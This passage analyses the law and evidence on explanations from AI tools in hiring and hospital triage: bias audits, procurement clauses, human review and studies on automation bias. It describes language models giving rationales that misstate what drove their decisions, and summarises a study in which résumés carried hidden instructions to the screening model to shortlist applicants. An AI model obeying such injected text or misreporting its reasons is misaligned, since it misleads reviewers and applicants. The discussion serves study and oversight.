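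The auditor repeats the calculation for race or ethnicity and then for combinations of race or ethnicity with sex. A combined group can have a lower ratio than either category shows alone. In the department's worked example, women's impact ratio is 0.979 and the lowest ratio for any racial group is 0.84, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.789. Only 17 of them applied, and 7 advanced. If one more had advanced, their ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as this one does, but must justify the omission and still report the group's numbers.

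When a tool gives scores instead of verdicts, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above that median. The impact ratio compares these rates. It can miss disparities that matter to applicants, because employers seldom use the median as the cutoff. If half the men and half the women at the hospital scored above the median, the ratio would be 1.00. But if the hospital interviewed only the top 300, and 200 of them were men, women's chance of an interview would be half that of men.

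None of these calculations examines an explanation. They are minimum requirements, though, and the Code defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation" that includes testing for disparate impact but is not limited to it. A hospital could pay its auditor to test the rationales as well, although it is not required to.

### What the public and the candidates learn

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool, and keep all this online for at least six months after it stops using the tool.

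The employer must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice lists the job qualifications or characteristics that the tool will assess, which is the closest the law comes to requiring an explanation. The hospital might list nursing qualifications and ward experience. It probably wouldn't list gaps in employment, because it doesn't know that they affect the tool's output, and the audit doesn't compare the list with the tool's behaviour. The employer can also post one general notice on its website to cover every vacancy.

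The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. All of this happens before the decision, so the rejected nurse cannot learn from it why the tool turned her down.

### The four-fifths rule

Many readers of these audits look for the number 0.8. It comes from guidelines used by US federal agencies, under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on discrimination at work, has called this threshold "merely a rule of thumb". At the hospital, the ratio for women would have fallen below 0.8 only if the tool had put forward fewer than 240 of them.

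Local Law 144 does not adopt this threshold or any other. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says that the law does not require any specific action in response to an audit's results, but that federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply.

Under those laws, a low ratio is supposed to have consequences. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, describes the Trump administration as attacking the federal protection against practices with a disparate impact. Burrows writes that under civil rights law, the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. The answer depends on the tool's real criteria, so an employer who relied on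 unverified rationales could get it wrong.

### How the law has worked

Five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for evidence of compliance. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer might have no such tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

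Groves and colleagues studied the same regime from the auditors' perspective in *Auditing Work* (2024). According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the study, auditors reported trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law allowed employers to cherry-pick favourable results.

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16 percent used test data, and the rest were unclear about which they used. Some of the test data had little to do with hiring, including one audit's scores from a random number generator.

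Fifty-three percent of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the finding in *Null Compliance* that 96 percent of the ratios in 13 distinct reports were above 0.8. Those reports contained 386 ratios, about 30 each, so many audits can include a ratio below 0.8 even when a large majority of all ratios are above it.

Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the ratios could move if everyone with missing information belonged to a single group. Suppose another 200 people applied to the hospital without stating their sex. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected them, women's selection rate would be 270 out of 1,200, or 22.5 percent, and their ratio would fall from 0.90 to 0.75. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would rise to about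 1.31. Under the extreme single-group assumption, 70 percent of the published ratios that the researchers could recalculate could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28 percent when they assumed that applicants with missing information resembled the others.

#### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the Comptroller's staff interviewed officials at three city agencies, read the department's procedures, and called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints. The staff also rechecked 32 companies whose published audits the department had reviewed. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which performs bias audits.

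DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three-quarters of the test calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. The department had found one problem among the 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. These are all failures to do the calculation properly or to publish it, so even if the department had caught every one, it would not have found a false rationale.

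The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations and part of an eleventh. It promised to route complaints properly, check that audits happen every year, and make more use of interviews, demonstrations of tools and system documents. A demonstration might at least let an official see a tool's verdict and its rationale together. The department declined to investigate why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to look fully into all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Enforcement therefore still depends on complaints from candidates, who rarely know whether the law covers a tool.

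The department has since gained more staff, a larger budget and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former senior federal consumer protection official. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) says algorithmic decision-making is one of his early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but the content of bias audits has not changed.

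Connecticut drew on New York's law for a framework that starts in October 2027, but it chose written notices over mandatory audits. The National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the legislature dropped an earlier requirement that employers state the core reasons for an adverse decision.

### Auditing the text of explanations

An auditor who did examine the rationales could start by checking whether men and women receive equally good ones. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested five language models for such differences, using 80 short scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgements. Each scenario had two versions, identical except for a sign of the person's sex, race, age or religion, usually a name. The prompt stated the decision and asked the model only to justify it.

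Veldanda compared the paired explanations on length, number of separate reasons, emotional tone, hedging, reading difficulty and vocabulary. The two explanations in a pair differed in length by an average of 30 words and a median of 13.5. The average difference was 74 words for Qwen3 32B and about 13 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Qwen3 occasionally wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other.

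All the measures showed statistically significant differences, but this is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds. Veldanda tested whether the typical size of the differences, ignoring their direction, was above zero. Any two texts that are not identical will differ a little in length or vocabulary, so even an unbiased model could produce a significant result. Comparing two names from the same group would have shown how much of the variation was noise.

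The results that show the direction of each difference are more informative and more modest. Women received explanations about 17 words longer than men's, with more separate reasons. Applicants identified as Muslim received fewer separate reasons than Christian applicants. Four of 25 such comparisons were significant at the 5 percent level, compared with about one expected by chance alone. None of the four concerned race.

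None of this tests whether the explanations were true. The models had not made the decisions, so they had no reasons of their own to report. Veldanda left out factual correctness because checking it would have required known right answers or expert judgement.

To calculate one of the measures, the *Explanation Faithfulness Proxy*, Veldanda asked the same model to justify the opposite decision and measured how much the text changed. A model gets a low score if it writes much the same thing for both decisions, but it gets a high score if it invents a fitting reason for each. Such a model would call the nurse's ten months on a ward too short when justifying her rejection, and praise the same ten months when justifying advancing her. The two texts differ a lot, but neither mentions the gap. Veldanda calls the measure a heuristic and warns against treating it as direct evidence of faithfulness.

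Instructing two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to treat everyone with equal care, cut the difference between groups on this proxy by 78 to 95 percent. Veldanda points out that the explanations may simply have become equally generic. The same instructions did not significantly reduce the differences in length, tone or reading difficulty. Even if they had, the hospital could have sent men and women equally long and warm letters that all cited ward experience and all gave the wrong explanation.

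### The case for a narrow audit

A bias auditor needs records of who applied and who advanced, but does not need to run the tool or see inside it. Wright and colleagues note that employers and their auditors typically have no direct access to the provider's system or training data, so an audit that required such access might never happen. The same calculation works for a language model, a video interview system or a panel of recruiters, so in principle a regulator can compare them. In practice the comparison is less exact, since 54 percent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected had an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate.

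Counting outcomes can also reveal a disparity that accurate explanations would not. If the hospital's tool gave all 730 rejected women a true reason, each would know why she was rejected, but none could tell from her own letter that women were advancing less often than men. Someone would have to add up the cases to see that. A law against discrimination needs those totals whether or not anyone also tests the reasons, and adding duties to the law might lead still more employers to conclude that their tools fall outside it.

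The argument supports keeping the audit narrow, provided that people describe the result just as narrowly. Some describe it more broadly, such as a provider quoted by Gerchick and colleagues, which said its audit had ensured that its screening features were free of influence from "any biases", although the published version omitted the number of applicants in each group. A hospital that publishes a ratio of 0.90 can say how often its tool put forward women compared with men. To say anything about the letters, it would have to run the tool again on edited applications, which it cannot do with only the auditor's spreadsheet of past outcomes.

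## What buyers ask about explanations before they purchase a tool

A hospital is most likely to get access to run such tests before it signs the contract, while the provider still wants the sale. Suppose a public hospital is buying a triage tool for its emergency department. Nurses will type notes about each arriving patient. The tool, which runs on a language model, will assign an urgency level from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait) and write a short rationale.

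When buying a tool, a US veterans' hospital follows memos from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), while a hospital in the EU can attach the European Commission's model clauses to its contract. Such documents can require that an explanation exists, that people can understand it, that someone can inspect its basis, or that someone tests whether it is faithful. Only a test of faithfulness would reliably have caught the false reason in the nurse's rejection letter.

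### The tender

The hospital states its requirements in the tender. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, encourages federal agencies to obtain documentation that supports "explainability". A footnote defines this as an agency's "ability to provide evidence or reasons for system output". The definition is close to NIST's *Explanation* principle, so the triage tool would satisfy it by giving any rationale at all. The footnote adds that clear documentation helps if users can understand it. An agency that copied this wording into a tender would only be asking bidders to provide explanations and, at most, to make them understandable.

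The agency should also tell bidders if it expects a "high-impact" use, in which the output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. In a companion memo, M-25-21, OMB presumes that assessing patients' risks and deciding who gets federal benefits are both high-impact. A benefits office buying a tool to sort claims would therefore have much the same duties as the hospital.

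M-25-22 also recommends detailed product demonstrations in realistic conditions. During one, a nurse could ask the provider to change a single fact in a patient's notes and run the tool again. The memo doesn't suggest this test, but it would take a minute and might be the most informative part of the meeting.

IEEE 3119, a procurement standard from the engineers' association IEEE, guides public buyers through defining the problem, evaluating providers and products, and negotiating and monitoring the contract. A hospital that follows this process still has to decide what evidence about explanations it wants.

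### The provider's documents

Bidders answer buyers' questions about explanations with documents. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) require technical documentation that covers the tool's general logic, main design choices and test results, with signed and dated reports. The instructions for use must describe, "where applicable", the tool's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. These instructions must be correct and clear, so a provider may not claim an explanation feature that the tool lacks. Even when the instructions describe the feature correctly, some of the explanations it produces may be wrong.

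In Britain, the NHS's Digital Technology Assessment Criteria cover clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability, and usability and accessibility. None of these five areas is specifically about explanations, although a provider could list misleading rationales as a hazard in its clinical safety file. Under the UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish how a tool works, how staff use it and how people can appeal. A hospital can use these records to learn from an earlier buyer, but they describe the tool in general and don't explain individual decisions.

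#### The FDA's independent-review criterion

American providers of clinical software have a further reason to show the basis of a recommendation. Federal law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, a health professional can "independently review the basis" of each recommendation and so need not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that providers describe in plain language how the algorithm works, the data behind it and how it performed in clinical validation. The FDA is wary of exempting software for urgent decisions, which leave little time for review, so an emergency triage tool would probably count as a device even if it explained its recommendations. Software that suggests a treatment for a routine condition is more likely to be exempt.

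Suppose software recommends a drug and cites the patient's blood pressure and a clinical guideline. The doctor can check the reading, open the guideline and decide whether the drug is appropriate. This protects the patient, which is the criterion's purpose, even if the software chose the drug for some other reason. On a strict reading, "the basis" ought to mean the real one, so a provider that displayed an invented basis would not meet the criterion. But the criterion does not require anyone to rerun the software to check whether the displayed basis is real.

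### The impact assessment

M-25-21 requires a federal agency to assess a high-impact tool before using it, but none of the required items concerns explanations. The assessment must cover the tool's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its potential effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and the schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.

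A hospital could raise a tool's explanations under potential effects when it assesses the tool. M-25-21 requires agencies to give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. A claimant who appeals against a reason that played no part in the decision will waste the appeal, and an assessor could record that as a risk. The independent reviewer could then ask what evidence the agency has that the stated reasons played a part in the decision.

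### The contract

Article 6 of the European Commission's clauses requires a tool to be transparent enough for the buyer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Annex E is meant to list the specific measures but contains only an instruction to describe them there, so a hospital buying a tool has to write the most important part itself. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells similarly calls the article on accuracy "an empty shell" because the annex that should set the required levels is blank.

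Article 14, which is optional, goes further. It requires the provider to help the buyer give affected people a "clear and meaningful explanation", much as Article 86 of the AI Act does. The provider must also supply the information needed to explain a particular output and to let the person "verify the way in which the AI System produced" it. This comes closer to requiring a test of faithfulness than any other provision discussed here, but it doesn't require anyone to carry out the verification. The material it lists, such as source code, data sets and technical specifications, would be of little use to a patient. Being able to resubmit an edited case would help far more, but the article doesn't mention this.

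Under Article 20, the hospital may audit the provider once a year and after any substantial modification. A provider that fails to fix the defects in time is in default. However, the auditor checks compliance with the clauses, so false rationales might not count as a defect if the hospital wrote nothing about faithfulness in Annex E. The hospital would have to pay any outside auditor, whatever the result. It would also have to pay a reasonable fee for the provider's own costs, unless the audit found that the provider had failed to meet its obligations.

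US federal contracts give the buyer stronger rights to run tests. Memo M-25-22 requires them to let the agency evaluate the tool regularly, using data that resembles real use and that the provider should not be able to see. The provider must supply the access and time this requires. The memo lists performance, risks and effectiveness as the subjects of evaluation. An agency could test the faithfulness of explanations under risks, but it would have to decide to do so itself.

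The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other federal agencies, has also written a clause for buying language models. Its March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required tools that reason in steps or look things up to summarise their intermediate actions and decision points, with links to the material they used. A nurse could use the links to see which guideline the tool had retrieved. The summary would be weaker evidence because it is another rationale written by the model. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) reported that the June draft still called for "human-oversight and traceability tools".

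The final version of GSA's AI contract clause took effect on 19 October. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". That last phrase is broad enough to include the faithfulness of the model's explanations. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026), so a contractor could not use its standard terms to forbid such a test. A federal hospital with this clause in its contract can therefore test the model's rationales whenever it likes, but it doesn't have to.

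### The acceptance test

At acceptance, the hospital decides whether it has received what it ordered. Under the European Commission's clauses, "Delivery" happens when the provider informs the hospital that the tool meets all agreed conditions and is ready for use. The provider must first test the tool against metrics and thresholds set in advance, in the hospital's environment if the hospital asks. The clauses are a schedule to a larger agreement and, as Sanchez-Graells notes, contain no conditions on acceptance, so the hospital has to put those in the main contract.

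If the main contract only requires the tool to explain its outputs, a staff member can sign the form after opening ten cases and seeing that each has a rationale.

M-25-21 requires federal agencies to test high-impact tools before deployment. An agency without access to a tool's code, model or data must test it another way, such as by "querying the AI service and observing the outputs". Submitting edited cases is a form of querying, so an agency could use this method, which OMB already recommends, to test whether a tool's explanations are faithful.

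The provisions sort as follows:

| What the provision secures | Provisions |
|---|---|
| An explanation exists | OMB's definition of explainability in M-25-22 |
| People can understand it | OMB's footnote on documentation; Article 6 and the first part of Article 14 in the European Commission's clauses |
| Someone can inspect its basis | The rest of Article 14, which is optional; the FDA's independent-review criterion; the summaries and links in GSA's March draft |
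| Someone tests its faithfulness | No provision from OMB, GSA, the FDA or the European Commission requires this. The rights to evaluate and audit could allow it |

### A truthful bid with no evidence of faithfulness

Suppose the triage tool lowers a patient's urgency when the notes mention frequent earlier visits, and the provider doesn't know this. A man who has come in twelve times this year arrives with chest pain, and the tool puts him at level 4. Its stated reasons are that the pain was brief and that his pulse and blood pressure are normal.

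The hospital asks in its tender whether the tool explains its outputs. The provider says yes and attaches this rationale as a sample. When asked whether staff can understand the explanations, it cites a survey in which 54 of 60 nurses called them clear. When asked whether staff can inspect the basis, it shows a screen that highlights the pulse and blood pressure in the notes and links to a triage guideline. When asked about testing, it reports that the tool gave the same level as a senior nurse in 880 of 1,000 past cases.

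All four answers are true, and the hospital could verify them, but the provider would have given the same answers if the rationales had been faithful. A bidder that had carefully tested its explanations could not have shown this in the tender, and the tests it paid for would have earned it no marks.

### Rewriting "outputs shall be explainable"

The hospital can replace that sentence with questions that a sample and a survey don't answer:

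1. **How does the tool produce its explanations?** The provider should say whether they come from the calculation that set the urgency level, from a separate method that estimates how much each input contributed, or from a model writing text. If a model writes them, the provider should say whether it does so before or after it sets the level.
2. **What does an explanation claim about the facts it cites?** It might claim that the level would have been different without them, or only that they appear in the notes. Until the provider chooses, no test result can show that an explanation is false.
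3. **When you changed one fact in a real case and the level changed, how often had the original explanation left that fact out?** The provider should list the facts it changed and give the number of cases in which the level changed, as well as the percentage. An omission rate of zero means little if it rests on four cases.
4. **How often did an explanation cite a fact that made no difference when you changed it?** In the chest pain case, the provider would alter the pulse and blood pressure to see whether the level moved.
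5. **Do people who have read an explanation predict the tool's output on similar patients better than people who have not?** The provider should report the scores of both groups. Nurses' opinions of the explanations don't count.
6. **Which version did you test, on whose cases, and who ran the tests?** The answer should identify the model, its instructions and its settings, and include the results for each case.
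7. **May we run these tests on our own cases before we accept the tool?** If the provider licenses the model from another company, it should confirm that the licence allows this.

Federal buyers already expect most of what Question 6 covers. When an agency lets a provider do the testing, M-25-22 requires the results to be detailed enough, if practicable, for someone else to verify or reproduce them.

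Many bidders may have to answer "we have not tested this". If so, the hospital can give more marks to a bidder with evidence, plan its own test, or buy the urgency levels and have the provider switch off the rationales. Switching them off would be awkward where the law requires an explanation, but an untested rationale would not be a safe way to comply with a duty of accuracy.

### Expertise, bargaining power and licensed models

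OMB expects agencies to assemble a team for these purchases, which might include staff from procurement, IT, privacy, civil rights and program evaluation. A small hospital may have only one procurement officer, who also buys equipment such as beds. Because Annex E is left blank, the buyers least equipped to draft it must do the hardest drafting themselves. Sanchez-Graells expects public buyers who hoped for "plug and play" guidance to be disappointed.

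Even a very large buyer has to compromise. GSA softened several terms after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer. Will reports that if a contract is terminated for cause, GSA capped what the contractor owes for decommissioning a model at 25 percent of the affected order. A hospital placing a single order has much less leverage and may get no bids if it makes all seven questions compulsory. Scoring the answers is safer than rejecting every bidder who can't supply them.

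Some providers also sell models they don't control. GSA's March draft made the contractor responsible for the model developer's compliance with the clause. But a contractor that only licenses a model may be unable to make the developer disclose how it works. The June draft also put the burden on the contractor. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes a duty of due diligence, which a contractor could meet by passing the terms down or obtaining an attestation that the developer had implemented them. In the final clause, the duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data.

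A provider that licenses its model from a developer will struggle to show a hospital how the model works internally, but it can still test edited cases by submitting them through the same connection it uses for real patients. This requires no disclosure by the developer. The provider has to pay for the extra queries, though, and the developer may later change the model, so that the results no longer describe the hospital's tool. GSA's clause partly addresses this by giving contractors seven days to report material changes that make outputs less truthful or degrade performance, but a provider that has never tested its rationales would not notice if a change made them less faithful.

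Testing also takes less technical skill than reading source code. Triage nurses know which facts should and shouldn't change a patient's urgency, so they can choose which ones to edit, and someone with a spreadsheet can count the results. Hospitals that buy the same version of a tool, with the same instructions and settings, could split the work and share their findings.

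## What a human reviewer can learn from an explanation

A hospital that buys a tool without testing its explanations may still expect its staff to notice false ones. Many rules on automated decisions also treat a person who can overrule the software as a main safeguard. That reviewer usually works from the applicant's or patient's file, the tool's output and the explanation. Reviewers can often tell from these that a decision is wrong, but they can rarely tell that an explanation is false, because the file describes the person and contains almost nothing about how the tool behaves.

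### What the law counts as human review

Human involvement before a decision is made may take the decision outside the legal rules on automated decisions. Human involvement can also matter legally afterwards, when the person affected asks someone to reconsider.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if an organisation's staff really decide. When a contract or the person's consent permits a fully automated decision, Article 22(3) lets the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

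The article does not define human intervention, but the EU's data protection authorities do in their *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018). They warn that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, including anything the person adds when contesting it. If a recruiter at the hospital confirmed all 1,430 of the tool's rejections without opening an application, the decisions would still be solely automated.

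In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a case about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender who receives the score draws strongly on it. Involving a loan officer at the end of the process therefore doesn't necessarily take the score outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk tools so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the tool's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on software. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For hiring and triage tools, these duties now start in December 2027. A reviewer who believes a false rationale has not interpreted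 the output correctly, so Article 14 gives providers a reason to supply faithful explanations. However, it does not expressly require anyone to test them.

California's test of human involvement, which Zweifel-Keegan sets out, also depends on the reviewer's understanding, analysis and authority. In the nurse's case, a trained recruiter could meet this test and still believe the false rationale. The nurse's rejection would then fall outside California's rules, and she would lose the right to ask how the tool had processed her information.

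#### Colorado's definition

Colorado's 2026 law defines "meaningful human review" in more detail. The reviewer must be trained to review the decision and have authority to override it, must consider the primary evidence, and must not default to the tool's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use and limitations, the categories of inputs, and "the principal factors used to generate the output".

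That last phrase concerns the tool, not the applicant. On a strict reading, the hospital would not satisfy it by giving the reviewer the model's false rationale. But the law doesn't specify how a deployer should identify the principal factors. It also lets the deployer withhold source code, model weights and other trade secrets from the reviewer.

Someone who gets an adverse decision can ask for this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the attorney general's adopted rules specify when a company may decline. According to Staney, a company that accepts must confirm the request within 10 days and finish within 45, and AI "may not assist" in the review.

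### Colorado's presumption about scores

The adopted rules also make it harder for an employer to describe a decision as a human one. Under Rule 6.2, as Staney quotes it, an output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a hiring decision if it includes "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" or something similar about the person, and the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". If the hospital's recruiter saw the tool's assessment of the nurse before deciding, Colorado would presume that it materially influenced the decision.

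Under Rule 6.3, the presumption applies even to a hiring manager who reviews work samples and interviews every candidate, if the manager also looks at each candidate's AI score. That manager can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of the review, but a manager who just hires the top name on a ranked list cannot.

The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. The list also includes evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output.

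The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that the attorney general asked in August for comments on the standard for material influence. Both proposed standards let employers rebut the presumption. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, predicted that employers would find the second easier to satisfy, and the October draft adopted it.

Crenshaw objected that the October draft "conflates correlation with causation". That draft applied the presumption when the output matched the final decision, so it covered a trained reviewer who had reached the same conclusion independently. Under the adopted wording, which Staney quotes, the presumption depends on whether the employer saw the output. The objection is still partly right, because seeing a score doesn't prove that it changed the decision. But a recruiter who agrees with the tool usually can't show what she would have decided without it, unless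 she wrote that down first.

Staney adds that the rules have been adopted but are not yet final. A court order has also paused enforcement of the law until two weeks after a judge rules on xAI's challenge to it.

### How far reviewers follow a tool

Experiments on recruitment suggest that Colorado's presumption is reasonable. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened applicants for 16 occupations with recommendations from a simulated AI. The researchers matched the quality of the résumés and signalled race through names and affiliations. People chose candidates from each group at equal rates when they had no recommendations or when the recommendations favoured no race. When the recommendations favoured one group, people chose that group's candidates up to 90 percent of the time. Some followed biased recommendations that they rated as poor or unimportant.

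The participants had the résumés in front of them and were free to disagree with the recommendations. An employer could describe the same conditions to rebut Colorado's presumption, so the fact that a recruiter read the file is weak evidence that the tool didn't sway her. The study's design may exaggerate the effect, though, because the candidates were similarly qualified and their résumés gave people little reason to reject a recommendation. They might do so more often when one candidate is clearly better.

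In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some worked with a system that discriminated and others with one the researchers had programmed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Choices made with the fair system were less biased by gender, although the professionals' own biases still affected those choices.

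*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline whose staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the tool show wrong scores for some calls. Staff did not know which scores were wrong, but they were still more likely to override those scores than correct ones. They had information from the caller and from official records, so they could recognise a score that didn't fit. This is observational evidence from one agency, but it shows that reviewers with good information of their own can catch errors even without an explanation.

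### Questions about the file and questions about the tool

An explanation gives a reviewer specific claims to check. Suppose the hospital's job description calls two years of ward experience desirable, and a recruiter reviews the nurse's rejection:

| Question | What the recruiter needs | Answer in the nurse's case |
|---|---|---|
| Is the cited fact in the file? | The application | Yes. It shows only ten months of ward work |
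| Is the fact relevant to the criteria? | The job description | Yes. It mentions ward experience |
| Does the fact support the outcome? | The application and the job description | Yes, to some extent. Ten months is well short of two years |
| Did the fact affect the tool's output? | Results from the tool on edited applications | No. The tool would reject her with five more years of ward work |
| Did anything the explanation omits affect the output? | Results from the tool on edited applications | Yes. The tool would put her forward if the gap were closed |

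The false rationale passes every check the recruiter can make from the file. If the recruiter upholds the rejection, the nurse may get a second letter with the same false reason and a person's name under it. One sample notice in the Colorado Department of Law's August draft tells a student that "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision", then lists the principal reasons. The hospital could truthfully use that sentence in its letter, and the nurse would probably assume the reviewer had verified the reasons too.

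If the job description instead asked for at least six months of ward experience, the recruiter would see that her ten months were enough and that the stated reason did not support a rejection. The hospital could then put her forward, although it still wouldn't know about the gap.

Explanations are worth checking against the file because language models often get facts in the file wrong too. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models as recruitment screeners, using 210 résumés for 14 jobs. In some tests, the résumé contained an instruction to the screening software, such as to shortlist the applicant. These instructions succeeded about 96 percent of the time with weak safeguards and less than 6 percent with better ones. When they succeeded, the model's decision, its assessment of the person's qualifications and its stated reasons could contradict one another.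 Contradictions sometimes appeared even when the decision stayed the same.

A recruiter could catch many of these problems by reading. For example, if a rationale praised an applicant's nursing licence but the application didn't mention one, the recruiter would know something had gone wrong. Roy and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean visible agreement between the output, the résumé and the rules. They say their audit does not establish whether an explanation represents the model's internal computation.

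The recruiter could also ask the language model whether the gap had affected its verdict. The answer would be another rationale, which would be no easier to check than the first.

If the recruiter considers the nurse's application afresh and puts her forward, she gets the interview without needing to know why the tool rejected her. This is a good reason to give people a real second decision, but it helps only the applicants who ask for one. The tool would go on rejecting others with gaps in their employment, and the hospital would have no reason to correct it. However, a recruiter who starts from the rationale may spend the whole review deciding whether ten months is enough and pay little attention to the rest of the application.

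### Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 457 clinicians. The clinicians read short cases about patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some saw only an AI model's predictions, while others also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. For some cases, the researchers used models they had deliberately biased, for example by patients' age.

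Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73 percent of the time. The other conditions changed this as follows:

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Standard model, with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, with heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps could have exposed the bias, since some highlighted parts of the image that were irrelevant to the diagnosis. Yet they recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased predictions, and that difference was not statistically significant. An error would probably be even harder to catch when the explanation hides it, as the nurse's rationale does.

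In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues compared two types of explanation by giving 220 physicians chest X-rays with advice the physicians believed came from an AI system. One type highlighted the relevant region of the image, and the other showed similar images from past cases. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the highlighted region were correct 92.8 percent of the time, against 85.3 percent for those who saw similar cases. When the advice was wrong, the figures fell to 23.6 and 26.1 percent. Highlighting the region helped physicians accept good advice more often than showing similar cases did, but it didn't help them reject bad advice. The comparison doesn't show whether they would have done better with no explanation.

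Explanations helped in a task where people could use them to check the answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people in total solved mazes with a simulated AI. The AI suggested an exit and, in some versions, highlighted a route to it. In hard mazes, people who saw the route were less likely to accept a wrong answer, because checking whether a line crosses a wall is much easier than solving the maze. In easy mazes, the explanations made little difference, since people could solve those unaided.

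*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) similarly argues from the wider research that explanations seldom help people and AI do better together than either does alone. It argues that an explanation is useful to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer.

A highlighted route through a maze can help a reviewer judge the software's answer even if the software found the exit in some other way. The reviewer can check the route against the maze, just as a doctor can check a cited blood pressure reading and guideline before prescribing a drug. Such an explanation may reveal nothing about what drove the output. The rationale in the nurse's case helps less, because no rule sets how much ward experience justifies a rejection.

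#### Ratings compared with tests of faithfulness

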